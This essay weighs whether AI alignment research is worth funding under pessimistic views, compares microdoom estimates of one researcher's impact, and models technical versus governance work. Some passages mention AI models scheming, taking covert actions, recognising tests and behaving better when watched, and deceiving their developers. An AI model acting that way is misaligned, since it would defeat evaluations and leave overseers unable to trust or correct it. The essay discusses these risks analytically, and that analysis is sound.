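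If alignment had a one-in-a-million chance of success, spending $10 billion to double that chance would save 8,300 lives on average, at $1.2 million each. To show that alignment research is poor value, a pessimist therefore needs a reason to think either that the chance is far lower than Yudkowsky told Roose or that $10 billion would not come close to doubling it.

A reader of the 2022 post compared the problem to a plane crash at sea. The survivors know that land lies to the west but not how far. An optimist thinks it is a few miles away and a pessimist thinks it is a thousand, but they can agree on how far they have swum and that they should keep swimming. They need to agree on the second point only if swimming is their one option. If they could also try to signal a ship, the pessimist should probably do that instead, even if a rescue is unlikely. MIRI changed its strategy for similar reasons.

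### Too little time

Yudkowsky and Soares think that more researchers would hardly improve the odds, because the field lacks the basic understanding it needs. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an international AI project to a team of alchemists, who would be no better at making gold together than alone. On this view, no increase in effort that people could achieve soon would do much to raise the probability of success. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to make adult humans more intelligent first and then leave alignment to them.

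Their book supports this with analogies. Engineers often discover a space probe's faults only after launch, when they can no longer reach it. A nuclear reaction can escalate faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an adversary who looks for unusual cases the designers missed, and with AI, that adversary may be the system itself. Kraus replies that analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. The book also compares AI training with natural selection, which gave humans a taste for unhealthy food. But engineers can pause AI training, test the results and make changes, which no one could do with natural selection.

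One commenter on MIRI's strategy update thought that somebody could solve alignment within ten years. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades searching for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, until Einstein made rapid progress without that assumption. The commenter wanted more researchers with different starting assumptions and worried that MIRI's move towards policy would produce fewer.

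The history of physics shows that sudden progress is possible, but not how often it happens, because people remember Einstein and forget the fields that made little progress. A stronger argument against pessimism is that few people have tried to solve alignment. If only 20 people have tried something, their failure is weak evidence about what 200 people with different ideas would achieve.

A pessimist could also accept that research is making progress but expect it to finish too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty. Its main premise is that AI developers are "not on track" to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. *How hard a problem is alignment?* agrees that the field does not look on track, and guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done. But it recommends more research, with the field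 growing at more than twice its present rate, and gaining extra time if possible.

A pessimist can reasonably think that more alignment work is worth a lot or a little, depending on when they expect superintelligence to arrive. Suppose 15% of the work is done and researchers complete another 5% each year, so they need 17 more years. If superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 20 years, they have a 15% chance of finishing first. Working twice as fast would cut the time to eight and a half years and raise the chance to 57.5%. But if superintelligence is certain to arrive within five years, they would be at most 65% finished even at double speed, and a partial solution may be useless.

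In MIRI's reasoning, the value of technical work depends on policy. Bourgon wrote that alignment research would be less likely to produce results in time "if policy interventions fail to buy the research field more time". If those interventions succeed, research that looked too slow could become useful, provided its results still apply to the systems people eventually build.

### Better behaviour in tests

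Pessimists have to explain why they remain pessimistic when training visibly improves how models behave. In September 2025, for example, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study that compared how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, before and after training meant to stop them from scheming. Such a comparison is hard to interpret because models may recognise tests and behave differently when they don't suspect one.

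A large improvement in a model's measured behaviour can raise the chance that its training worked by much less. In an invented example, researchers think there is a 20% chance that their training will make a model honest everywhere, a 40% chance that it will only teach the model to behave during tests, and a 40% chance that it will do nothing. They run the experiment, and the rate of covert actions falls 20-fold, from 10% to 0.5%. This rules out the possibility that the training did nothing, but the rate would have fallen this much whether the model had become honest or had only learned to behave during tests. The chance that the training made the model honest therefore less than doubles, from 20% to 20/(20 + 40), or 33%.

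The same training may also fail on a more powerful system. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. If training that makes today's models honest had only a one in ten chance of working on the more dangerous system, the experiment would raise the chance of success on that system from 2% to 3.3%.

Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why they expect such a clean break. If systems become more capable gradually, researchers can test a method on each generation and use the result to predict how it will work on the next. This is a good reply for failures that get gradually worse. It is less convincing for systems recognizing that they are being tested, because even Holden Karnofsky, who is much more hopeful, expects that problem to grow. He noted in *Success without dignity* (2023)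 that more advanced systems seem harder to test without their noticing "tells" that they are in training.

### Solutions that nobody uses

Yudkowsky's 2022 post also describes how good research could fail to change anything. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems warn a company's managers that its newest system may be planning to deceive them. The managers ask what to do, but nobody knows how to build a system without this problem. The company carries on because the warning might be wrong and competitors are close behind. Yudkowsky wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world a year or so later.

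If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, everyone capable of building a dangerous system has to use the alignment solution. If there are five such developers and each has an independent 80% chance of using it, the chance that all five do is only about 33%.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a single international institute would be more careful. They note that the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a dangerous test after three earlier attempts, and that NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after three delays. They suspect that an AI institute would also proceed at the fourth attempt, because another postponement would be embarrassing. Two disasters are poor evidence for this, because looking only at disasters leaves out the projects that managers cancelled. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they are less confident about institutions than about machine intelligence.

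Technical work can also make developers more likely to use a solution. In a footnote to MIRI's update, Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the change of strategy, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to work on safety standards and on technical evidence that would persuade regulators and decision-makers at AI companies.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a working method and a 20% chance that developers would use it, so the overall chance of success is 2%. Research that raises the chance of a working method to 12% adds 0.4 percentage points. Research that raises the chance of adoption to 30%, by making the method cheaper or the danger more obvious, adds a full point. A pessimist who doubts that developers will use a solution therefore has a reason to prefer some kinds of technical work to others, but not necessarily a reason to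 abandon technical work.

### Other dangers and the value of survival

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk of extinction can make it less important to reduce that risk, although people often assume the opposite. He considers existential risk in general, but his argument applies to alignment because people who survive misaligned AI may soon die of something else.

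In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is only 4v if the risk is 20% per century, but 999v if it is 0.1%.

Suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r on average, counting this century, so the value of the reduction is

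f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. But reducing the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. One point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%.

We can adapt the model to alignment by assuming that misaligned AI threatens only this century, while all other dangers together pose a constant risk b in every century. Reducing the risk from AI by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × (1 − b) × v/b.

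| Risk per century from other dangers | Average future if people survive this century | Value of one point less AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 4 years of human existence |
| 2% | 50 centuries | 49 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 999 years |

The research reduces the risk from AI by the same amount in every row, but its value differs 250-fold. Even in the top row, the benefit is large by ordinary standards. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would save an average of 66 million people alive today, after allowing for the 20% chance that something else kills them. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth doing for present people alone. He disputes the belief that its value is astronomical because so many people could live in the future.

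He finds that more generous assumptions do not support that belief. Even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of the value of one century in his model. Assuming that centuries grow more valuable over time raises the value of reducing risk further, but it does so most for optimists, because they expect more centuries in which to benefit.

A pessimist's best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries. Assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards, Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 16 centuries of human existence if the period lasts for two centuries, but only 0.1 centuries if it lasts for 50. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance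 of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend a great deal on surviving if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall. People may become wiser, but he has seen no detailed account of how that would reduce risk enough. Economic growth may lead societies to spend more on safety, but in the leading model of this effect, the danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists worry about new technology. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but it probably wouldn't help against misaligned AI for a long time.

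He leaves aside the most important possibility here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Bourgon's update mentions lower existential risk as a possible benefit of aligned AI. If successful alignment cut the other risks from 20% to 0.1% per century, starting next century, removing one percentage point of AI risk would be worth eight centuries instead of four years. But aligned AI could also make other dangers worse, for instance by helping people design weapons.

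A pessimist who is unsure whether risk will fall should still give that possibility a lot of weight. If there is a 10% chance that other risks drop to 0.1% per century and a 90% chance that they stay at 20%, the expected length of the future is about 105 centuries, compared with five if they are certain to stay at 20%. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, makes a similar point about two estimates of annual risk, one ten times the other. Someone who finds both equally credible should value the future almost as if the lower estimate were the better guide, because most of the expected future lies in the cases where that estimate is right.

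### How much probability is left

A very low chance of success by default can be a reason to expect *more* from alignment work. Let p(0) be the chance that alignment succeeds with no work, and p(∞) the chance with as much work as could be done in time. The gains from all that work must add up to p(∞) − p(0). An optimist who puts p(0) at 80% can therefore expect work to add at most 20 percentage points in total, while a pessimist who puts it at 5% could expect as many as 95.

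If each spreads the available percentage points evenly over 20 doublings of effort, the optimist expects each doubling to raise the chance of success by one point, and the pessimist expects 4.75. But a pessimist who thinks there is an 85% chance that no feasible effort would be enough has only ten points to spread, which gives half a point per doubling. So this reply works against people who think alignment is hard, but not against those who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, think people at their present level of ability are almost certain to fail.

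Pessimists who think more alignment work is worth little still have to consider that they may be wrong. Suppose a pessimist's main view gives alignment a one in a million chance, but there is a 5% chance that this view is mistaken and the real chance is 50%. Work that doubles the odds of success adds about one in a million if the main view is right and 16.7 percentage points if it is wrong (from 50% to 66.7%). On average it adds 0.83 points, nearly all of which comes from the 5% chance that the main view is wrong. When choosing what to work on, the pessimist should therefore pay close attention to what would help if the main view is wrong.

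### Success without exceptional competence

Karnofsky wrote *Success without dignity* partly as a reply to Yudkowsky. He thought the chance of avoiding an AI takeover was above 10% even if the groups working on existential risk from misaligned AI stopped growing, gained no more influence and had no very surprising insights.

In his account, companies first have to build safe AI systems of roughly human ability. He thought this might be extremely hard or might need hardly any special effort. It would be easier if supervisors rarely rewarded deception by mistake, if they checked each step of a system's work as well as the result, and if capable systems did not naturally develop ambitious goals. Companies could also use fairly simple precautions, such as training some AI systems to look for dangers in others.

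Safe systems might then greatly outnumber unsafe ones and help people deal with them. The safe systems could find a cheap alignment method that works on more powerful systems, demonstrate the danger in a way that persuades governments to impose strict controls, or fix security flaws so well that people could contain even very capable systems.

Karnofsky discusses three main objections. The first is that AI systems may become far more capable than people before anybody has safe human-level ones. The second is that human-level ability may bring ambitious, misaligned goals. The third is that a few misaligned systems may be able to cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones far outnumber them. He thought each objection was less than 50% likely to be right. If each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, there would be a 22% chance that all three were wrong, which is consistent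 with his estimate. Someone who gave each an 80% chance would get less than 1%.

Part of Karnofsky's case has weakened since 2023. The most capable models that year had received only small amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and he considered this favourable. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and companies now use far more reinforcement learning.

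Karnofsky concludes that people "aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve" and that extra effort is most valuable when things could go either way. A 10% chance of success doesn't by itself show that extra effort is valuable, because the outcome could depend mostly on luck, like the coin toss in 2040. He answers that many kinds of work can add to good luck, including alignment research, security, monitoring and clear communication with the public. He contrasts this with the view that only a miracle can help, so nothing matters except buying time and supporting exceptionally brilliant researchers. He compares flawed safety measures to a bed net with holes, which may still protect the person under it.

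### Planning for convenient worlds

The advice to consider worlds where work matters can easily become an excuse for wishful thinking. In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky imagined someone with a clever scheme that will almost certainly fail. This person reasons that if the objections to the scheme are right, everyone will die anyway, so it makes sense to act as if the objections are wrong.

Yudkowsky objected that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They assume away each unwelcome fact they meet, and after five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a probability of 1 in 3,125. He also thought that such schemes are usually harmful and take resources from people who are preparing for the world as it is. If humanity survives, he expects it to be because something turned out easier than expected and people who had kept facing the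 facts were ready to take advantage of it. A commenter who disagreed with most of the post agreed with him about this.

It is reasonable to consider the possibility that alignment is fairly easy, but it is a mistake to ignore how likely that is. Suppose the probability is 10%. A scheme would raise the chance of success by five percentage points if alignment is fairly easy, but lower it by one point if it isn't, because the scheme would occupy researchers who could have done something better. People who simply assume that alignment is easy expect to gain five points, but the average effect is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1, a loss of 0.4 points. A different project that added three points in the easy case and did no harm in the hard one would gain 0.3 points on average. A pessimist should support that project, even though it will probably achieve nothing.

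Yudkowsky would probably say that 10% is too high. He argues that mistakes in a difficult and unfamiliar field usually make things worse. An engineer who has misunderstood rocketry, for example, should expect an explosion, not a rocket that reaches its target on half the fuel. Karnofsky presumes instead that an AI takeover is a fairly specific event and that anyone who is certain of it needs a very strong argument. But even if Yudkowsky is right that bad surprises are much more common, they cannot lower a one-in-a-million chance of success by much, whereas a single good surprise could raise it enormously.

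## Estimates of what one more researcher adds

Anyone weighing a career in AI safety against another needs to know how much one person would change the chance of success. Several people have tried to calculate this since 2015, and some state the answer in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives on average.

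The estimates range from about 0.01 to almost 300 microdooms. Part of this gap comes from disagreement about AI, and part comes from people dividing the wrong quantity by the number of researchers.

### Three questions

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt and a collaborator published an online calculator for the probability that joining the AI safety community averts an existential catastrophe. They thought this probability was too hard to guess directly, so they asked users for three other numbers:

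- R, the existential risk from highly capable AI, given all the safety work that people will do
- d, the share of the bad outcomes that people would avert if the safety community were twice as large
- N, the number of people who will be working on safety by the time somebody develops those systems

If every bad outcome is an alignment failure, R is 1 − p(E), and R × d is what a doubling of the field adds to the chance of success. Getting from a doubling to one person requires a response curve. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used the logarithmic curve from his model of problems of unknown difficulty. If the curve is a + b ln N, doubling N adds b ln 2, so b equals R·d/ln 2. One more person adds b/N, or

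R·d / (N ln 2).

Suppose R is 10%, d is 10% and N is 2,000. Doubling the field then adds one percentage point, an average of 5 microdooms for each of the 2,000 extra people. The first of them adds about 7 microdooms and the last about 3.6.

The calculator's makers expected its answers to be within a few orders of magnitude of the truth. They also suggested a threshold of a one in ten billion chance of averting a catastrophe. Fewer than ten billion people share whatever influence humanity has over the future, so someone whose chance is much lower than that can probably use their share better elsewhere. Seven microdooms is about 70,000 times the threshold. But the threshold is very low, because a person with the skills for AI research could probably have much more than an average person's influence in other work too.

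One user objected to using N, the field's eventual size, because people who join early may matter more than people who join at the end, since some work can't be sped up by adding more people. One of the makers replied that this probably changes the answer by less than a factor of ten, since a field that ends up larger will usually have been larger along the way.

Uncertainty about N has a large effect on the estimate. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the calculation should use the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average N. If N is equally likely to be 500 or 8,000, its average is 4,250, which gives 3.4 microdooms in the example above. Averaging the results for the two sizes gives 15 microdooms, because one more person adds much more in the smaller field.

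He used the same reasoning to compare work aimed at general AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arrival 20 to 70 years away. The median guesses he collected from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less likely. In a second model, where extra work today attracts more people and keeps the field proportionally larger, work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. He warned that both results depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

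### The microdoom model

In 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar estimate from different inputs. The writer supposed that an ideal AI safety workforce of 100,000 people would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns along the way, and that the field then had 350 people. One more person would avert 49 microdooms. The formula

0.20 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000)

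gives almost the same answer, 49.6.

This is Cotton-Barratt's method in another form. Growing from one person to 100,000 takes 16.6 doublings, so each doubling removes 1.2 percentage points of risk, compared with one point in the earlier example. This estimate is 49 microdooms instead of 7 almost entirely because it assumes a field of 350 people instead of 2,000.

Raising the field's ideal size alone from 100,000 people to ten million lowers the estimate only from 49 to 35 microdooms. The assumed 20-point reduction in risk matters much more, since halving it halves the estimate, and the writer offered no evidence for it. The curve is also implausible for a very small field, because it implies that the second AI safety researcher in history cut the risk by 1.2 percentage points, or 12,000 microdooms.

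The figure of 350 people is well out of date. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI, which is a broader category. The table shows how the estimate of what one more researcher adds changes with the count, using R and d of 10% each for the 2015 method.

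| People in the field | 2015 method, in microdooms | 2023 model, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| 350 (the 2023 figure) | 41 | 50 |
| 600 (technical only, 2025) | 24 | 29 |
| 1,100 (technical and non-technical, 2025) | 13 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 9 |
| 3,000 ("a few thousand") | 5 | 6 |

McAleese's count is rough. He used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated their staff from their websites. A researcher at CHAI objected that the count covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so leaves out many academics and several Chinese groups. The researcher also said CHAI had 18 people, not the 10 McAleese listed. Other entries are too high. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work, and the list includes Apart Research twice, once with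 10 people and once with 40.

Undercounting is probably the larger problem. McAleese's 2022 count had fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, but his new one has more than 100. If later counts keep including people whom earlier ones missed, estimates of what each person adds will keep falling.

The field will also keep growing before dangerous systems arrive. McAleese found that the technical workforce had grown by about 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate from its 2025 count of 1,100 people, it would have about 2,900 in five years and 7,400 in ten. With R and d at 10%, one more person would add about 5 microdooms at the five-year size and 2 at the ten-year size, compared with 13 if N is the 2025 count.

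### Average and marginal effects

The 2023 writer also estimated how much impact varies between researchers, assuming that the 350 people already in the field were together cutting the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 286 microdooms each. In the logarithmic model, those 350 people also cut the risk by about 10 points, but the next person would reduce it by only 49 microdooms. Both figures can be right, because 286 is the average effect of the people already there and 49 is the marginal effect of one more, which is the only figure relevant to someone deciding whether to join.

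On a logarithmic curve that starts from one person, N researchers have a total effect of b ln N, and the next researcher adds about b/N. The average effect per researcher is therefore ln N times the marginal effect. Using the average to estimate what one more researcher adds overstates it by a factor of 5.9 in a field of 350 and 7.6 in a field of 2,000.

A 2022 spreadsheet on the Effective Altruism Forum mistakenly used an average to estimate what one more person would add. Its creator wanted to know how far someone's opinions about AI would have to change before a career in AI safety stopped looking valuable. In one part, the creator assumed that if AI would be misaligned by default, the alignment community had a 10% chance of averting disaster, then divided that chance by the expected number of people in the community. A commenter replied that this gives the average contribution. If 1,000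 people have some chance of averting disaster, 500 people probably have much more than half that chance, so the second 500 add less than the first.

The creator then added a correction based on how much the community would still achieve at half its size, assuming that each additional person's contribution is smaller by a constant proportion. If half the people would achieve 70% as much, the next person adds 38% of the average. With 1,000 people and a 10% chance, the average is 100 microdooms per person, and the next person adds 38.

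Another commenter thought the correction was a nitpick, because nobody knows the shape of the curve and returns might increase. One brilliant researcher might not be able to solve alignment alone, but an organisation built around that researcher might. With increasing returns, the next person can add more than the average. This is a fair objection to any particular correction factor, but it doesn't justify using the average, which is right only if everyone adds the same amount.

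### Two calculations from April 2026

In April 2026, a writer on LessWrong published two new estimates, a deliberate underestimate and a best guess. The same month, a first-year university student choosing a career published another on the Effective Altruism Forum and tried to make every assumption in it modest.

| Input | LessWrong, underestimate | LessWrong, best guess | Effective Altruism Forum |
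|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | not used | not used | 0.75% |
| Effect of safety work | 1% chance of a 1% cut, by the whole field | 50% chance of a 5% cut, by the whole field | 5% of the risk for each doubling |
| Size of the field | 10,000 people | 2,500 people | 15,000 researcher-years in total |
| Working time | 20 years | 5 years | 3.6 years |
| What is at stake | 83 billion years of life | 500 billion years of life | 90 billion people, including future ones |
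| Chance that nobody else would do the work | not used | not used | 30% |
| Result for each year of work | 40 years of life | 1 million years of life | as good as giving $5.1 million to charity |

The LessWrong writer multiplied the whole field's effect by the years of life at stake and divided by the number of researchers, so the key number is an average effect per researcher. The underestimate is 0.01 microdooms per researcher, and the best guess is 10. If returns are logarithmic from the first researcher onwards, the best guess for one additional researcher is 1.3 microdooms.

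That calculation leaves out the level of risk. The writer multiplied the 5% reduction in risk directly by all the life at stake, which is correct if 5% means five percentage points, or if extinction is otherwise certain. If it means a twentieth of a 10% risk, or half a percentage point, the best guess falls from 10 microdooms to 1.

The student did include the level of risk and called it the most important input. The student estimated that the whole career would do as much good as donating $13.6 million to GiveWell's recommended charities, assuming that those charities save a life for about $4,000 before an adjustment for the arrival of advanced AI.

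As a rough check, Cotton-Barratt's formula gives 0.036 microdooms per researcher-year, assuming a 0.75% risk, a 5% cut per doubling and 15,000 researcher-years. The student counted the 3.6 years as 1.7 years of average work, because beginners produce less, and allowed a 30% chance that nobody else would have done it. That leaves 0.018 microdooms for the career, or about 1,650 lives out of 90 billion, which would cost $6.6 million to save at $4,000 each. The published figure is twice as high. This may be because the student described the career as a share of the field's total output, and dividing up the field's total effect that way would give an average.

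In May 2026 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the student had wrongly attributed the 0.75% figure to the group, whose actual 2022 estimate was 25%. The student had used an AI model to find sources and could not remember where the figure came from. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

If d, the fraction of the risk that the work removes, stays at 5%, correcting the estimated risk from 0.75% to 25% makes the career 33 times as valuable. But if work moves the risk along a logistic curve, someone who raises their estimate of the risk may have to lower d. Work that cuts a 10% risk by one percentage point would cut a 99% risk by only 0.12 points, so d would be about 0.1% instead of 10%.

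### Whether someone else would have done the work

According to the post, the student's 30% was a guess. The main evidence was that applications to MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people working in research was growing 1.25-fold. The student took this as a sign that a good replacement might not be available. It could equally mean that a growing number of capable people are competing for each place, which would make replacements easy to find.

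How much one more researcher adds probably depends on the job. A spring 2026 review of hiring in the field found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete such programmes that year, and reported a shortage of experienced researchers who could supervise them. An applicant who wins a fellowship probably displaces somebody almost as good, whereas a new research manager may allow an organisation to hire several people it would otherwise have turned away.

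Suppose someone takes a job in which they will avert 10 microdooms, and the runner-up would have averted 8. Taking the job adds 2 if the runner-up then leaves the field, or 7 if the runner-up finds other safety work and averts 5 there. If the organisation would otherwise have left the job empty, taking it adds the full 10. A person who counts only their own output will estimate 10 in all three cases.

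Replaceability also affects the comparison with donations. One reader argued that a donor who accepts the student's numbers should fund more AI safety work instead of giving to GiveWell's charities, and would need far less than $5 million a year to do as much good as a researcher. That is true if good candidates are waiting for funding. If organisations have money but can't find suitable people, funding another salary adds little, and a suitable recruit is worth much more than their salary.

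### Differences between researchers

The 2023 writer assumed that 10% of researchers account for 90% of the field's impact. Under that assumption, the median researcher averts 31 microdooms and a researcher at the 90th percentile averts 269. The mean is 286, so more than 90% of researchers fall below it.

The 2022 spreadsheet's creator argued that people who don't know where they will fall in the distribution of impact should expect the mean, not the median. This is correct for someone drawn at random from the field. But if organisations hire the strongest candidates first, expanding the field adds someone they would otherwise have rejected, whose expected impact is probably below the mean.

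Researchers' estimates of what they add should also change as they learn how good they are. If a tenth of researchers do nine-tenths of the good, the rest average a ninth of the overall mean. Someone who first expected to add 7 microdooms, and who finds after two years that they will not be in the top tenth, should lower that estimate to about 0.8. They might then do more good in another job.

The student used a less extreme distribution from a 1989 study of Norwegian universities, in which the less productive half of the researchers produced 15% of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person. The student applied 0.3 to the first two years of a career and 0.7 to the next two. The study is evidence about academic productivity, but it may understate the differences that matter here, because two researchers with the same number of publications can have very different effects on the risk.

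### Research that raises the risk

These calculations all assume that safety research does no harm. One reader of the student's post believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. A commenter on the 2022 spreadsheet wrote that the field might give decision-makers a false sense of safety, and that researchers who want recognition might publish dangerous ideas.

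The student proposed a simple way to include this. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each doubling of the field cuts the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that each doubling raises it by 10%. The expected value of d is then

0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10% = 8%.

With a 10% risk and 2,000 people, one more researcher averts 5.8 microdooms on average instead of 7.2. The correction is small only because the possible harm is no larger than the possible benefit. If a doubling that backfires raises the risk by 50%, d falls to 4%. If it raises the risk by 90%, the expected benefit disappears.

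The probability of harm may also be higher than in the student's example. A commenter cited the default settings in a model of a small AI misalignment project by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The settings assume a 96.4% chance that the project has no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. If good and bad effects are equally large, the expected harm cancels three-sevenths of the expected benefit, compared with a ninth in the student's example.

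A single probability of harm for the whole field doesn't account for researchers' ability to choose what to work on. The reader who raised the objection told the student that adjusting the inputs mattered less than having a theory of why past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating that harm. Even in the simple example, finding out whether the work is harmful before doubling the field, and stopping if it is, would raise the expected cut in risk from 8% to 9%.

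### How little is known about d

The student was least confident about d and wrote that nobody had measured it. The 5% came from the forum comment that corrected the 2022 spreadsheet. The commenter suggested a reduction of 5% to 10% per doubling, but only to illustrate how to spread the benefit over doublings. Shah's halving of the risk was also an assumption, and Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty gives similar figures only after someone guesses how much work alignment could require.

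Probably nobody can measure d directly, because humanity will develop these systems only once and won't see what would have happened with half as much safety work. The 2023 model implies that growing from 350 people to 2,000 cut existential risk by three percentage points, but no available data would show whether it instead cut the risk by 0.03 points or raised it.

With a 10% risk and a field of 2,000 people, a d of 1% gives 0.7 microdooms for one more researcher, and a d of 30% gives 22. Estimates of R, the total risk, vary at least as much. In a 2022 forecasting tournament cited by 80,000 Hours, AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, put it at 0.38%. Those groups at least answered the same question, after debating it at length. One user of the 2015 calculator said it had replaced his confusion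 about the chance of averting a catastrophe with confusion about the total risk and the effect of doubling the field. The calculator's makers thought people would still find those two quantities easier to guess.

Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should combine estimates like these with a prior, a judgement about how much good such work usually does, and give rougher estimates less weight. Suppose someone's prior is centred on one microdoom per researcher, give or take a factor of ten, and a calculation gives 100. If the calculation is also accurate to within a factor of ten, the combined estimate is 10 microdooms. If it is accurate only to within a factor of 100, the combined estimate falls to 2.5.

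## Using these quantities to choose between technical and governance work

Estimates of what one more person adds usually treat AI safety as a single field, but someone who joins it has to choose between technical work and governance work. People often choose by asking which is more likely to succeed. For example, someone who expects researchers to find a way to align AI systems, but doubts that companies and governments will act sensibly, may decide to become a researcher.

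The probability that a field succeeds doesn't show how much one more person would raise it. Success also means different things in the two fields, since a technical researcher may be trying to find a method and a governance campaigner may be trying to pass a law. Comparing a percentage point added to each probability requires knowing how much each changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe. That depends on whether the world needs both the method and the law or whether either would be enough.

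Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field in 2025 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, draws a similar distinction in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*. He lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work, including that AI systems improve at a fairly predictable pace and that Google spends enough computing power on alignment research instead of something more profitable. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the plan would have a 43% chance of working. Dickens wants more plans that work even if others fail. If three independent plans each had a 43% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be above 80%.

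### When a good outcome needs both

Suppose again that the only way to avoid catastrophe is for researchers to find a working alignment method in time (with probability T) and for developers then to use it (with probability G). The chance of a good outcome is

P = T × G.

With T at 80% and G at 30%, P is 24%. Raising T by one point adds 0.3 points to P, because the method helps only in the 30% of cases where developers would use it. Raising G by one point adds 0.8 points, because there will be a method to use in 80% of cases. Technical research is much more likely to succeed than adoption, but a one-point increase in G raises P nearly three times as much as a one-point increase in T.

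The choice also depends on how much it costs to raise each probability by a point. If the same budget could raise either T from 80% to 83% or G from 30% to 31%, technical work would add 0.9 points to P and governance work would add 0.8. In this model, money adds more to P when it goes to the probability it would raise by the larger proportion. Here, T would rise by 3.75% of its starting value and G by 3.3%.

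Progress may also be harder where the chance of success is already high. If T and G each follow a logistic curve with k = 1, 10% more technical work raises T from 80% to 81.5%, which adds about 0.4 points to P. The same increase in governance work raises G from 30% to 32%, which adds about 1.6 points.

A pessimist about alignment who accepted this model would avoid adoption work. If T were 1% and G were still 30%, raising T by one percentage point would add 0.3 points to P, while raising G by one point would add only 0.01, because developers would almost never have a method to adopt.

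### When a halt would be enough

Some governance work aims to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, which could avert the catastrophe even if nobody solves alignment. Let H be the chance of a halt that lasts, and assume for now that developers would use any method researchers found. Then

P = H + (1 − H) × T.

Raising H by one percentage point raises P by 1 − T points, because a halt makes no difference where alignment would have succeeded anyway. That is 0.9 points when T is 10% and 0.1 points when T is 90%. Optimism about technical research is therefore a reason to value a halt less, and to put more value on getting developers to use what researchers find. MIRI's move from research to campaigning for a halt fits its very low estimate of T. Someone more optimistic about research would usually do better to work on adoption than to campaign for a halt.

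An extra percentage point of T adds 1 − H percentage points to P. For someone who puts both T and H at 10%, an extra point of either adds 0.9 points to P, so they should choose whichever is easier to raise.

In practice, a halt might fail and developers might ignore a good method, so the two models need combining:

P = H + (1 − H) × T × G.

The table shows what one more point of each probability adds to P when H is 10%.

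| T | G | Chance of a good outcome | One point of T adds | One point of G adds | One point of H adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 12.7% | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 30% | 34.3% | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 90% | 82.9% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

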